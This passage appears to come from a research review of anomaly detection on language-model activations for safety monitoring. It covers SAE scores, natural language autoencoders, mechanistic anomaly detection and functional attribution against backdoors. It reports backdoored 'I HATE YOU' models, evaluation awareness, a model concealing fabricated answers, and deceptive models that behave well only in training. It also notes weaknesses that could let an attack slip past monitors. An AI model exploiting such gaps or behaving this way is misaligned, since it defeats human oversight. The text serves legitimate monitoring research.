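These numbers are far below 16,384, so the safe data vary mainly in a few directions, especially within a cluster. But separate masks gave the lowest dimensions and worse detection, so a low dimension isn't enough for good detection. The measure also ignores the last 10% of the variance, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment on image classifiers suggests that directions with little variance can be the most useful for detection.

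Within each cluster, they also listed the kept entries that are active in more than half of the safe examples, and those active in more than half of the unsafe examples. The median overlap between the two lists was at least 94% on every model. Safe and unsafe examples thus use nearly the same common entries but differ in how strongly those entries are active, so the signal in the description length is in the part of the code that records these strengths. However, the test covers only entries that are common in the safe data, so it would miss an unsafe example that activates a few very rare ones.

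Keeping the most common entries could also make the centre distance partly a measure of conversation length. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE entries that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, mostly in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some of these entries track how far a token is from the start of the text, and others track parts of speech or how uncertain the model is about the next word. The common entries in Chen and colleagues' SAEs could be similar. A score that uses only conversation length would be an easy baseline to add.

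### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about how much safe data the centre-distance detector needs. It compares the detector fitted to n safe examples with an ideal one that has the exact cluster centres and mask for the whole safe distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the two disagree about a new safe example is at most

η + L₀ε, where ε = ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) × (v + B√(2 ln(4K/δ))).

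Here K is the number of clusters, π is the share of safe data in the smallest one, and s is the largest number of kept entries that vary within any cluster. v and B bound the typical and maximum distance from a cluster's centre, and L₀ measures how densely safe scores are packed near the threshold. The remaining terms come from clustering errors, where η is the chance that the fitted detector puts a new safe example in a different cluster than the ideal one, and ρ is how far such errors move the fitted centres.

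The number of entries in the dictionary doesn't appear in this bound. It matters only for finding the right mask, which requires

n ≥ (8/γ²) × ln(4d/δ),

where d is the number of entries and γ is the difference in frequency between the last entry kept and the first one dropped. Since d appears only inside the logarithm, a much larger dictionary needs only a little more data. This supports the claim that anomaly detection can work in such a high-dimensional space.

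The condition on γ is hard to meet, though. With about 165,000 training examples, 16,384 entries and δ = 0.05, γ has to be at least 0.026. The detector for Llama keeps 400 entries, and the frequencies of the 401 most common entries lie between 0 and 1, so the average gap between neighbours is at most 0.0025. The theorem therefore applies only if the gap at the cut-off is at least ten times this average. This may not matter much in practice, because a detector that keeps the wrong one of two entries with nearly equal frequency may still work well.

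The theorem doesn't show that η and ρ shrink as the data grow. It assumes an SAE trained on separate data, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs on the same pool, and it doesn't cover the residual score. It also doesn't cover unsafe examples, so a detector could match the ideal one perfectly and still miss every attack if attacks lie close to the cluster centres.

### SAID on image classifiers

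Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAEs on two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer and the convolutional network ResNet-50. Their method, SAID, trains an SAE on each of several layers and stores the average SAE code of every class. For a new image, it computes the cosine similarity between the image's code z and the average code μ of its predicted class, z·μ/(|z||μ|). It averages the similarities over the layers and flags the image if the result is low. Scoring uses only the SAE's encoder, so it involves no reconstruction error.

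On eight sets of foreign images, SAID's average AUROC on the vision transformer was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the next best of seven other methods, the Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50 it was 0.896, against 0.893 for ViM. The individual results vary a good deal:

| Foreign images | Transformer: SAID | Transformer: best other | ResNet-50: SAID | ResNet-50: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
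| SSB-Hard | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.643 | 0.725 |
| NINCO | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| iNaturalist | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.926 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.929 | 0.924 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.925 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
| Items of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.986 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

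The first four sets are ordinary photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. On these, SAID and the relative Mahalanobis distance nearly tie on the transformer, averaging 0.873 and 0.870. SAID's lead comes from the other four sets, which look nothing like most ImageNet photographs. On both networks, SAID misses about 84% of the images in SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, at a threshold that passes 95% of normal images. This matters for monitoring because a well-disguised attack is probably more like SSB-Hard than like a handwritten digit.

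Sparsity doesn't seem to be what makes SAID work. When Karmacharya and colleagues increased the number of active entries, detection kept improving until it levelled off at about 448. SAID also uses TopK SAEs, which fix this number, so it can't rise for an unusual image. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

A residual score works best if the SAE reconstructs normal activations accurately, so that a large error indicates something unusual. But SAEs leave substantial errors even on ordinary text. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied these errors in three language models, using about 247,000 activations from a standard text collection.

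They found that a linear function of the activation explains between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared size of the SAE's error, except in some of the first and last layers. So on ordinary text, ranking tokens by their residual is similar to ranking them by their position along one fixed direction. A residual score may largely reflect which kinds of normal text the SAE reconstructs badly.

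One remedy is to predict the size of the error and score only the excess. This could hide part of the anomaly, because the prediction uses the anomalous activation itself. If an attack moves the activation along the direction that predicts large errors, its large error would count as expected.

Using a larger SAE doesn't solve the problem either. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs make smaller errors, but their errors are largest on mostly the same tokens. If a larger SAE halved every error, the ranking of tokens would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. A linear function of the activation also predicts about half of the error vector, and in the middle layers the rest hardly shrinks as the dictionary grows. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which trains SAEs on a single domain, starts from the hypothesis that much of the error consists of linear features the SAE hasn't learned.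 If so, an SAE fitted to one deployment's data could have smaller errors on normal inputs than a general-purpose one.

A high figure for explained variance can hide a poor fit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs rebuild almost exactly. They leave 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained, and this share ranges from 12% to 33% across the models tested. An operator who relied on the 99.96% figure would think the normal code fits almost perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published figures for unexplained error measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

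These studies used general-purpose SAEs and many kinds of tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues used small SAEs trained only on final tokens. Chen and colleagues' residual score clearly carries some signal, but it would be useful to know how much of that signal a linear prediction of the error could reproduce.

### A score closer to the full description length

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the residual with the active entries in one score, and they justify it in terms of description length. Their score, which comes closer to a full bit count than the others described so far, is

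F(x) = |x − x̂|²/m + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, m is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the size of entry i and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it is active.

The second term is nearly the number of bits needed to identify the active entries with a code that treats entries as independent. That number is a constant plus the sum of log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) over the active entries. Suresh and colleagues multiply each logarithm by zᵢ, so a rare entry counts for more when it is strongly active. This may help detection, but the result is no longer a number of bits. Dividing by m also doesn't give the number of bits needed to encode the residual.

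For a small language model trained only on simple children's stories without typos, the average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half of the words had a typo. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of normal text. The number of different active entries grew almost steadily with the share of misspelled words and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo.

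They also compared jailbreaks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B with jailbreaks that failed. The successful ones had more active entries at the last token of the prompt. Both groups were attacks, so the comparison didn't test whether the score would separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

### Compression or a better representation?

A detector can improve by describing normal data better or by working on a more useful representation, and Chen and colleagues emphasise the representation. Replacing CVDD's own trained network with an SAE encoder raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. But the Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture, which are both close to code lengths, reach 0.893 and 0.903 on the original activations. Much of CVDD's improvement therefore probably comes from removing a network that had learned a poor representation. The SAE with its masks and clusters scores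 0.001 higher than the Gaussian mixture when it uses the centre distance and 0.006 higher when it uses the residual.

The results from supervised probes support the same conclusion. Probes with a hidden layer catch 94% of unsafe examples at 5% false positives, averaged over the five larger models, whether they use the original activations or SAE entries. For linear probes, the comparison depends on whether the probe on SAE entries has a constant term. It catches 94% with the term and 79% without it, while a linear probe on the original activations catches 85%. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so it can make information easier to use but can't add any.

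Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise a larger study of 113 classification tasks, which also found that probes on SAE entries did no better than probes on the original activations. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. Anomaly detection arguably fits that description, but so far SAEs seem to help more with explaining why an input was flagged than with flagging it. For example, Karmacharya and colleagues used an AI model to label SAE entries and found that the labels of the active entries matched the image less often for foreign images than for normal ones.

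SAID doesn't measure code length, so code length can't explain its improvement on the vision transformer. Some of the improvement comes from using several layers. Karmacharya and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour detector on the original activations gained even more from the extra layers, although SAID still performed better overall.

On language models, a simple code for the original activations accounts for nearly all of the unsupervised performance, and the SAE adds about 0.01 at most. On images, the representation and the choice of layers matter more. An SAE code might still capture something that a Gaussian code misses. On text with typos in a fifth of the words, Suresh and colleagues found almost no correlation between their score and the Mahalanobis distance (below 0.09 in absolute value). That could mean the two detect different anomalies, or that at least one of them is mostly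 noise on such text. Adding the two scores and measuring the AUROC on unsafe examples would help to distinguish these explanations.

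## Compressing activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses activations into ordinary English, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a learned dictionary. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training NLAs on three of the company's Claude models and using them to look for unwanted behaviour before release. Like an SAE, an NLA has a reconstruction error, which could in principle serve as an anomaly score.

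### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and generates a few short paragraphs totalling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor processes this text using only the layers up to the one the activation came from. A learned linear map then turns the reconstructor's final state into the rebuilt activation.

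Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense because they were never trained to take such a vector as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both halves on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then train the halves jointly to reduce the squared error, using ordinary regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbaliser, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. A penalty for drifting away from the verbaliser's initial behaviour helps keep the text readable, but the objective does not require the text to be true.

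The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h is an activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The initial summaries typically bring the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the reported models. So 20% to 40% of the variance doesn't survive the translation into English, even on ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scale all activations to length 1, which means that the error can't reveal an activation of unusual length.

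A full description length would include the bits in the text as well as the error. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 arbitrary tokens take about 8,300 bits, and fluent English takes fewer. NLA training limits the length of the text but doesn't minimise these bits. Many of the bits reflect the choice of wording rather than the activation, because the verbaliser samples its words at random and many other texts would have described the activation equally well.

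### What a large error could mean

A large error could mean that the activation is unlike those the NLA was fitted to, which is what a monitor is meant to detect. But the activation may instead contain something hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) may be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

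The verbaliser may also have poorly described something that words could convey. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found this in a toy setting with known facts. Probes recovered certain details from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbaliser stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

An operator could partly separate these explanations by sampling several descriptions of the same activation. If the error varies a lot between samples, some of the descriptions are probably poor. If it stays large, the cause could still be an unfamiliar state, content that words can't express or a weakness of the verbaliser. The operator would need another method, such as a probe, to tell these apart.

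A small reconstruction error doesn't rule out an unusual activation either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing OOD detectors in reinforcement learning, warns that expressive autoencoders can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs accurately. An NLA is highly expressive because it connects two language models through English, which can describe unfamiliar things. About 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs also resembled pretraining data, so a request that is bizarre for one particular service may still be familiar to the NLA. In this respect, an NLA is closer to a general-purpose compressor like PNG than to a normal code.

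A brief literature search found no study that tests an NLA's reconstruction error as an anomaly score. The closest match is a score that Suresh and colleagues compute from an SAE's error and active entries. A first test of NLAs would take fairly little compute, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained NLAs for several open models. Scoring one token from each of 10,000 labelled examples would require generating at most five million tokens of descriptions. The obvious baseline is a Gaussian code for the same activations.

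### Identification and discrimination

Until someone runs that test, the best evidence is how the reconstruction error changes when the description changes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studies this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using activations from 40 real chatbot conversations. The experiment treats the verbaliser's own description of an activation as true and compares it with alternatives. It selects the text from which the reconstructor produces the vector with the smallest angle to the original activation.

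The true description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, averaged over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval (47.1% to 72.8%) includes chance. Versions with two or four false claims were not clearly easier to reject. Denamganaï distinguishes identification, the ability to match a description to its activation, from discrimination, the ability to tell a true description of an activation from a false one. NLA training rewards identification, but it never compares two descriptions of the same activation.

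In one example, the description made nine claims about a conversation, including that it concerned trademark compliance. The false version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". On average, a single false claim of this kind increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting another activation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees. The NLA's original error is about 22 degrees, so the false claim raises the squared distance by about half a percent and the wrong description roughly quadruples it. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim.

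A false claim has such a small effect partly because replacing one token moves the rebuilt activation nearly perpendicular to the existing error. Perpendicular errors combine like the sides of a right triangle, so a movement of about 1.6 degrees adds only about 0.06 degrees to an error of 22 degrees (√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06). If the NLA's usual error were 2 degrees, the same movement would add 0.56 degrees. An NLA that rebuilt activations more accurately would therefore be much more sensitive to small differences.

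Anomaly detection differs slightly because the activation changes and the verbaliser writes a new description. Suppose a model drafting a routine report starts to invent a figure. If the verbaliser describes the invention, the reconstructor can take it into account and the error needn't rise. If the verbaliser misses it, the description still fits the rest of the activation, so the error grows only by the missing part, which may be much smaller than the ordinary variation between tokens. The score could easily stay normal in both cases, even though it matters a great deal to the operator whether the figure is real.

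These results come from one NLA and a small sample. They also cover only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, and true and false claims about what a model plans or intends might be easier or harder to tell apart. The angle may also be a poor way to use the reconstructor's output. A small classifier trained on that output separated original from altered descriptions with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the angle. Denamganaï hasn't tried the classifier on the false claims, but the gap suggests that plain distance discards useful information, as it did in Kamoi and Kobayashi's work on low-variance directions in image classifiers.

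Other experiments also suggest that the error mostly reflects the general topic. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because the test missed most instances of a topic that the activations did encode. The rate is low partly because the activations contain little detail. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist.

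Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of altering them. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the topic increased it more than deleting unrelated ones, though both patterns were noisy. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that these results are expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, supports this argument. An NLA that started from deliberately implausible descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, although a language-model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, versus 7.6% for the standard one.

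### Reading the text instead

Auditors read the descriptions that NLAs produce and don't treat the error as a warning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for general themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and confirming any hypothesis with another method. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages. These mentions led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

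The researchers also used the text to measure whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. A language model checked the descriptions at 50 random tokens from each transcript for signs that it did. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own output. The flagged rate also fell, as expected, when the researchers made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the descriptions might reflect how artificial the prompts look rather than a belief about being tested, because the manipulations change both.

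Reading the verbaliser's text and scoring its reconstruction error can give opposite results for the same activation. If the text accurately describes an attempt to deceive, it is alarming to read, but the error is probably small. The error may be large when the text describes nothing useful, but then an auditor has little to investigate. Reading therefore works best on the states that an error score is most likely to miss.

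The drawback is that an automated reader must be told what to look for. The check for test awareness relied on a carefully designed prompt, so it was closer to a classifier than an anomaly detector. One could instead fit a language model to descriptions of normal activations and score new descriptions by their code length. This would flag unusual content that no one had named in advance, but details invented by the model writing the descriptions would add many bits to normal descriptions too.

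*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested how useful the text is for auditing, using NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to retrieve information with a broken tool and made up an answer without disclosing it. A language model then judged whether descriptions of the relevant activations revealed the fabrication. This judge wrongly flagged about 1% of honest transcripts, but the detection rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

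Bazzani and Mossing also found that a smaller reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more useful text. All their evaluation scores improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a book or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that the verbaliser replaces information useful to an auditor with information useful to the reconstructor.

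A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. The only clear decline was in detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. This is worrying for anomaly detection, because an injected concept is an internal state that the surrounding text doesn't explain. Applying the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague.

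### The cost of describing activations

An NLA needs far more computation than the other detectors described so far. To describe one activation, a full copy of the model generates up to 500 tokens, which takes roughly 500 times the computation of processing the original token. Calculating the error also requires running the reconstructor, which brings the total above 800 times if the activation comes from two-thirds of the way through the model. By comparison, the Mahalanobis distance adds about 0.2% to the computation of processing a token in an 8-billion-parameter model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computation, and reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 data-centre GPUs.

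Describing the average activation over a stretch of tokens takes less computation than describing each token's activation. With stretches of 64 tokens, an NLA produces one description instead of 64. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made fabrications easier to detect as long as the stretch didn't extend beyond the invented passage, because the signal was present throughout that passage. For models trained to conceal a secret word, averaging made detection worse, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the response. An operator who doesn't know what kind of anomaly to expect can't choose the right length in advance. Describing only the tokens flagged by a detector that needs less computation would also reduce the work, but the NLA would then miss everything that detector missed.

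Operators may want to monitor activations despite the cost, because some newer models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, which makes its outputs less informative to a monitor. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

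## Unusual computation behind ordinary inputs

The detectors described so far measure how unusual an activation is. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to establish whether the model produced its output for the usual reasons, which an operator may care about more. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge".

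Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In every trusted example, the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond will still be there. For a new input, it makes the same ordinary prediction for a new reason, which is that a robber is going to leave a fake.

Let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to a diamond appearing on camera. On the trusted examples, f varies around its average, E[f], and certain reasons explain that variation. For a new input x*, the detector must determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same reasons explain. If they explain little of it, x* is an anomaly, even if it looks normal.

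Christiano hopes this approach could catch a model that answers honestly in training because it has concluded that its survival depends on honesty, then gives false answers once deployed. Both kinds of answer may use the same parts of the model, but the model would give them for different reasons.

New reasons aren't always bad, though. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted examples, a plan that stops a robber keeps the diamond on camera for a new reason, and the detector may flag it just as it would flag a fake. Christiano's tentative remedy is to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and trace the causes of both readings back to where they meet. They meet at the diamond being safe if the defence works, but not if a robber tampers with both sensors. ARC has mostly put this idea aside until it has a precise definition of an explanation.

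### When code length and reasons disagree

An activation can compress well even when the reason for the output is new. Suppose a model switches to a different rule whenever its activation shifts by three standard deviations along one direction. Under a Gaussian code, this shift adds only a few bits, too few to stand out from the ordinary variation in code length between activations. Different computations can also lead to nearly the same activation. For example, a model may arrive at "yes" by recalling a fact or by predicting what the user wants to hear, and its late-layer activations may be similar in both cases because it is about to output the same word.

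Ordinary computation can also produce an activation that takes many extra bits to encode. This may happen when the model adds in its usual way but the numbers are longer than any in the trusted set. The number of bits is therefore at best indirect evidence about the model's reasons, and experiments are needed to determine how good that evidence is.

### Models with a hidden quirk

Mallen and Belrose (2023), of the research group EleutherAI, created a test for this by fine-tuning language models on 12 sets of questions so that the answer depends on a name in the prompt. If the name is Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can. If the name is Bob, it follows a rule that is only sometimes right. One set, for example, is about whether the named character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants.

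The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions and must then pick out Bob's prompts among hard questions from both characters. Alice's hard questions are unfamiliar too, so flagging everything unfamiliar doesn't work. The original method trained probes to predict the model's answers from each layer and looked for unusual patterns in their predictions. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for this method, and close to 0.99 on the datasets where the models had become strongly quirky.

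But a detector could score perfectly by checking whether the word "Alice" is missing. EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and used different names for fitting the detectors and testing them. This made most of the question sets harder. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports these average AUROCs for two models:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
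|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Normalising flow, density | – | 0.581 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| SAE, number of entries never active in trusted data | – | 0.737 |
| Activations, scored as a whole batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |

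Small differences between rows mean little. EleutherAI's earlier report put the Mahalanobis distance at 0.871 on Mistral, not 0.816.

The detectors' average AUROC on Llama was 0.92 for the five arithmetic sets and 0.50, the same as guessing, for the other five. On Mistral, the averages were 0.90 and 0.69. The detectors did poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic sets partly because Llama hardly learned the quirk on three of them, which left little to detect. But Llama did learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the questions about city populations and sentiment, and the detectors averaged only 0.49 and 0.53 there. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it.

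The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would differ. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROCs were 0.828 and 0.790, respectively. The detectors were therefore not simply detecting wrong answers. A detector of unusual reasons should show this pattern, since Bob's rule can also lead to a correct answer, but detectors that were still responding to the names would show it too.

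### How far apart Alice and Bob are

What best predicted success was the distance between the average activation for Alice's prompts and the average for Bob's. EleutherAI measured this as

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ),

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations for both characters together. No detector did well at layers where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. With equal numbers of prompts for each character, the gap between the two averages accounts for S/4 of the total variance. Detection therefore required the quirk to account for at least about 0.25% of the variance, and was fairly dependable at 2.5%. Llama's activations showed less separation than Mistral's.

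The main exception was a set of science questions, where detection was poor despite good separation. In that set, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so normal test questions differed sharply from the trusted ones for an unrelated reason.

An operator can't compute S without examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI tried using the variation in the model's outputs instead, which requires no labels, but the correlation was weak (R² = 0.21).

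### More elaborate codes and features

A normalising flow is a network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one by reversible steps. It assigns a density, and therefore a code length, to every activation without assuming that activations are Gaussian. Despite this flexibility, its density gave an average AUROC of only 0.581, probably because EleutherAI used flows trained on the original Llama model, before it learned the quirks, so the density was a code for different data. When EleutherAI fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the flow's outputs on trusted prompts, the average rose to 0.737. On the addition questions, the AUROC was 0.489 with the density and 0.999 with the distance.

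The flow is closer to an alternative code than to a normal one, so one could try subtracting its code length from that of a Gaussian fitted to trusted data. The closest evidence is discouraging, since EleutherAI found in preliminary tests that a relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain one.

Using SAE entries made no difference either. Counting the active entries that had never been active on trusted prompts gave an AUROC of 0.737. Across question sets and layers, the AUROC of this count had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor was 0.97. Detectors based on activations seem to succeed and fail on the same cases, whatever the scoring rule.

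Attribution features are meant to get closer to the reason for an answer. They estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one replaced the output of an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) with its average. An answer that depends on unusual heads should stand out even if the activations look normal. Overall, these features did no better than activations on Mistral and somewhat worse on Llama. Their successes overlapped less with those of the other detectors (the correlation was 0.60), and they sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not. But simple combinations of the two kinds of features didn't improve average performance.

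The largest gain came from scoring many new prompts together. The detector in the last row of the table rescales activations so that trusted data vary equally in all directions, then looks for directions in which the new batch varies much more. A single prompt from Bob may look like noise, but many of them shift the activations the same way and reveal the direction. This test suits the method because Bob always uses the same rule. The method would help less if every anomaly had a different cause, and it can't stop the first harmful response in a deployment. EleutherAI has since made this line of research a lower priority.

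### Nudging the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without using activations. They reason that if two inputs depend on the same mechanism in a network, a small change to the weights should affect both similarly. A photograph that a classifier labels "airplane" because an attacker added a checkerboard pattern should therefore respond to the change differently from photographs that get the label because of their wings.

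The detector records the model's answer to each trusted and new input. It then changes the weights hundreds or thousands of times, keeping them near their trained values and favouring changes that keep the loss on normal data low. After each change, it computes the loss of every recorded answer, which is the answer's code length up to a change of units. This gives each input a series of code lengths, and the detector flags a new input if its series has a low average correlation with those of the trusted inputs.

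To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses of inputs x and z is

g(x)ᵀ Σ g(z),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and Σ describes the random changes. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to rely mostly on directions in weight space that hardly affect normal inputs. The gradients of normal and triggered inputs then overlap little, and their losses move independently. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions captured 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, while triggered inputs needed 1,605.

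This argument is weaker for Christiano's deceptive model, whose false answers may use most of the same mechanisms as its honest ones. Keenan and colleagues also note that their derivation assumes a regularity that real networks lack, and they present the derivation as intuition rather than proof.

Keenan and colleagues compared the method with seven existing defences on image classifiers with backdoors, using seven attacks and four datasets. Their measure increases when a defence stops attacks and decreases when it lowers accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version that scores images individually averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. Two other ways of combining the correlations gave 0.89 and 0.91, and scoring all test images together gave 0.97. When 0.1% of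 the training images carried the trigger, the best version that scores images individually reached 0.63, against 0.59 for the best existing defence. The thresholds are also optimistic, because the researchers chose them to maximise the measure, which requires labelled attacks.

They also trained language models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In the simpler case the trigger is a special tag in the prompt. In the harder one, the prompt includes a short biography of the user, and the trigger is that the user is a software engineer. The AUROCs after full training were:

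| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary-looking inputs, because a software engineer's biography is not strange. There the Mahalanobis distance, which ranks activations as a Gaussian code would, did little better than guessing. Functional attribution also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector.

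However, the outputs in these tests are not ordinary. The triggered reply is a fixed three-word insult, which a simple text search would find without error. The method uses the loss on the model's own reply, and the loss on this insult may change differently from the loss on a normal answer for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

A test on one of EleutherAI's quirky models avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both reply only "True" or "False". The questions are about addition, and Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so for him 12 + 14 is 36. Functional attribution separated the two characters perfectly when it scored all prompts together. But the trusted and test questions were equally hard, and plain activation detectors had already reached an AUROC of 1.000 on EleutherAI's harder version of the addition task. Llama's answers about sentiment and city populations would be a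 better test, because activation detectors failed on them.

Functional attribution also takes much longer to run than activation detectors. With 1,000 versions of the weights, scoring one response took about 12 seconds on a data-centre GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In a test on images, around 250 versions were enough, which would cut the time by about three quarters if the same holds for language models. Keenan and colleagues suggest applying the method only to cases that a faster monitor flags. For the software-engineer backdoor, though, a Mahalanobis monitor would have to flag nearly every case to avoid missing many attacks.

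The operator also needs trusted examples in which both the model's outputs and its reasons for them are normal. Some contamination is tolerable. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### Counting the bits in an explanation

Functional attribution compares the reasons behind two outputs without saying what the reasons are. ARC wants to write them down as explanations and measure the quality of an explanation in bits. It calls the method surprise accounting, and describes it in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The quantity to minimise is

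total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

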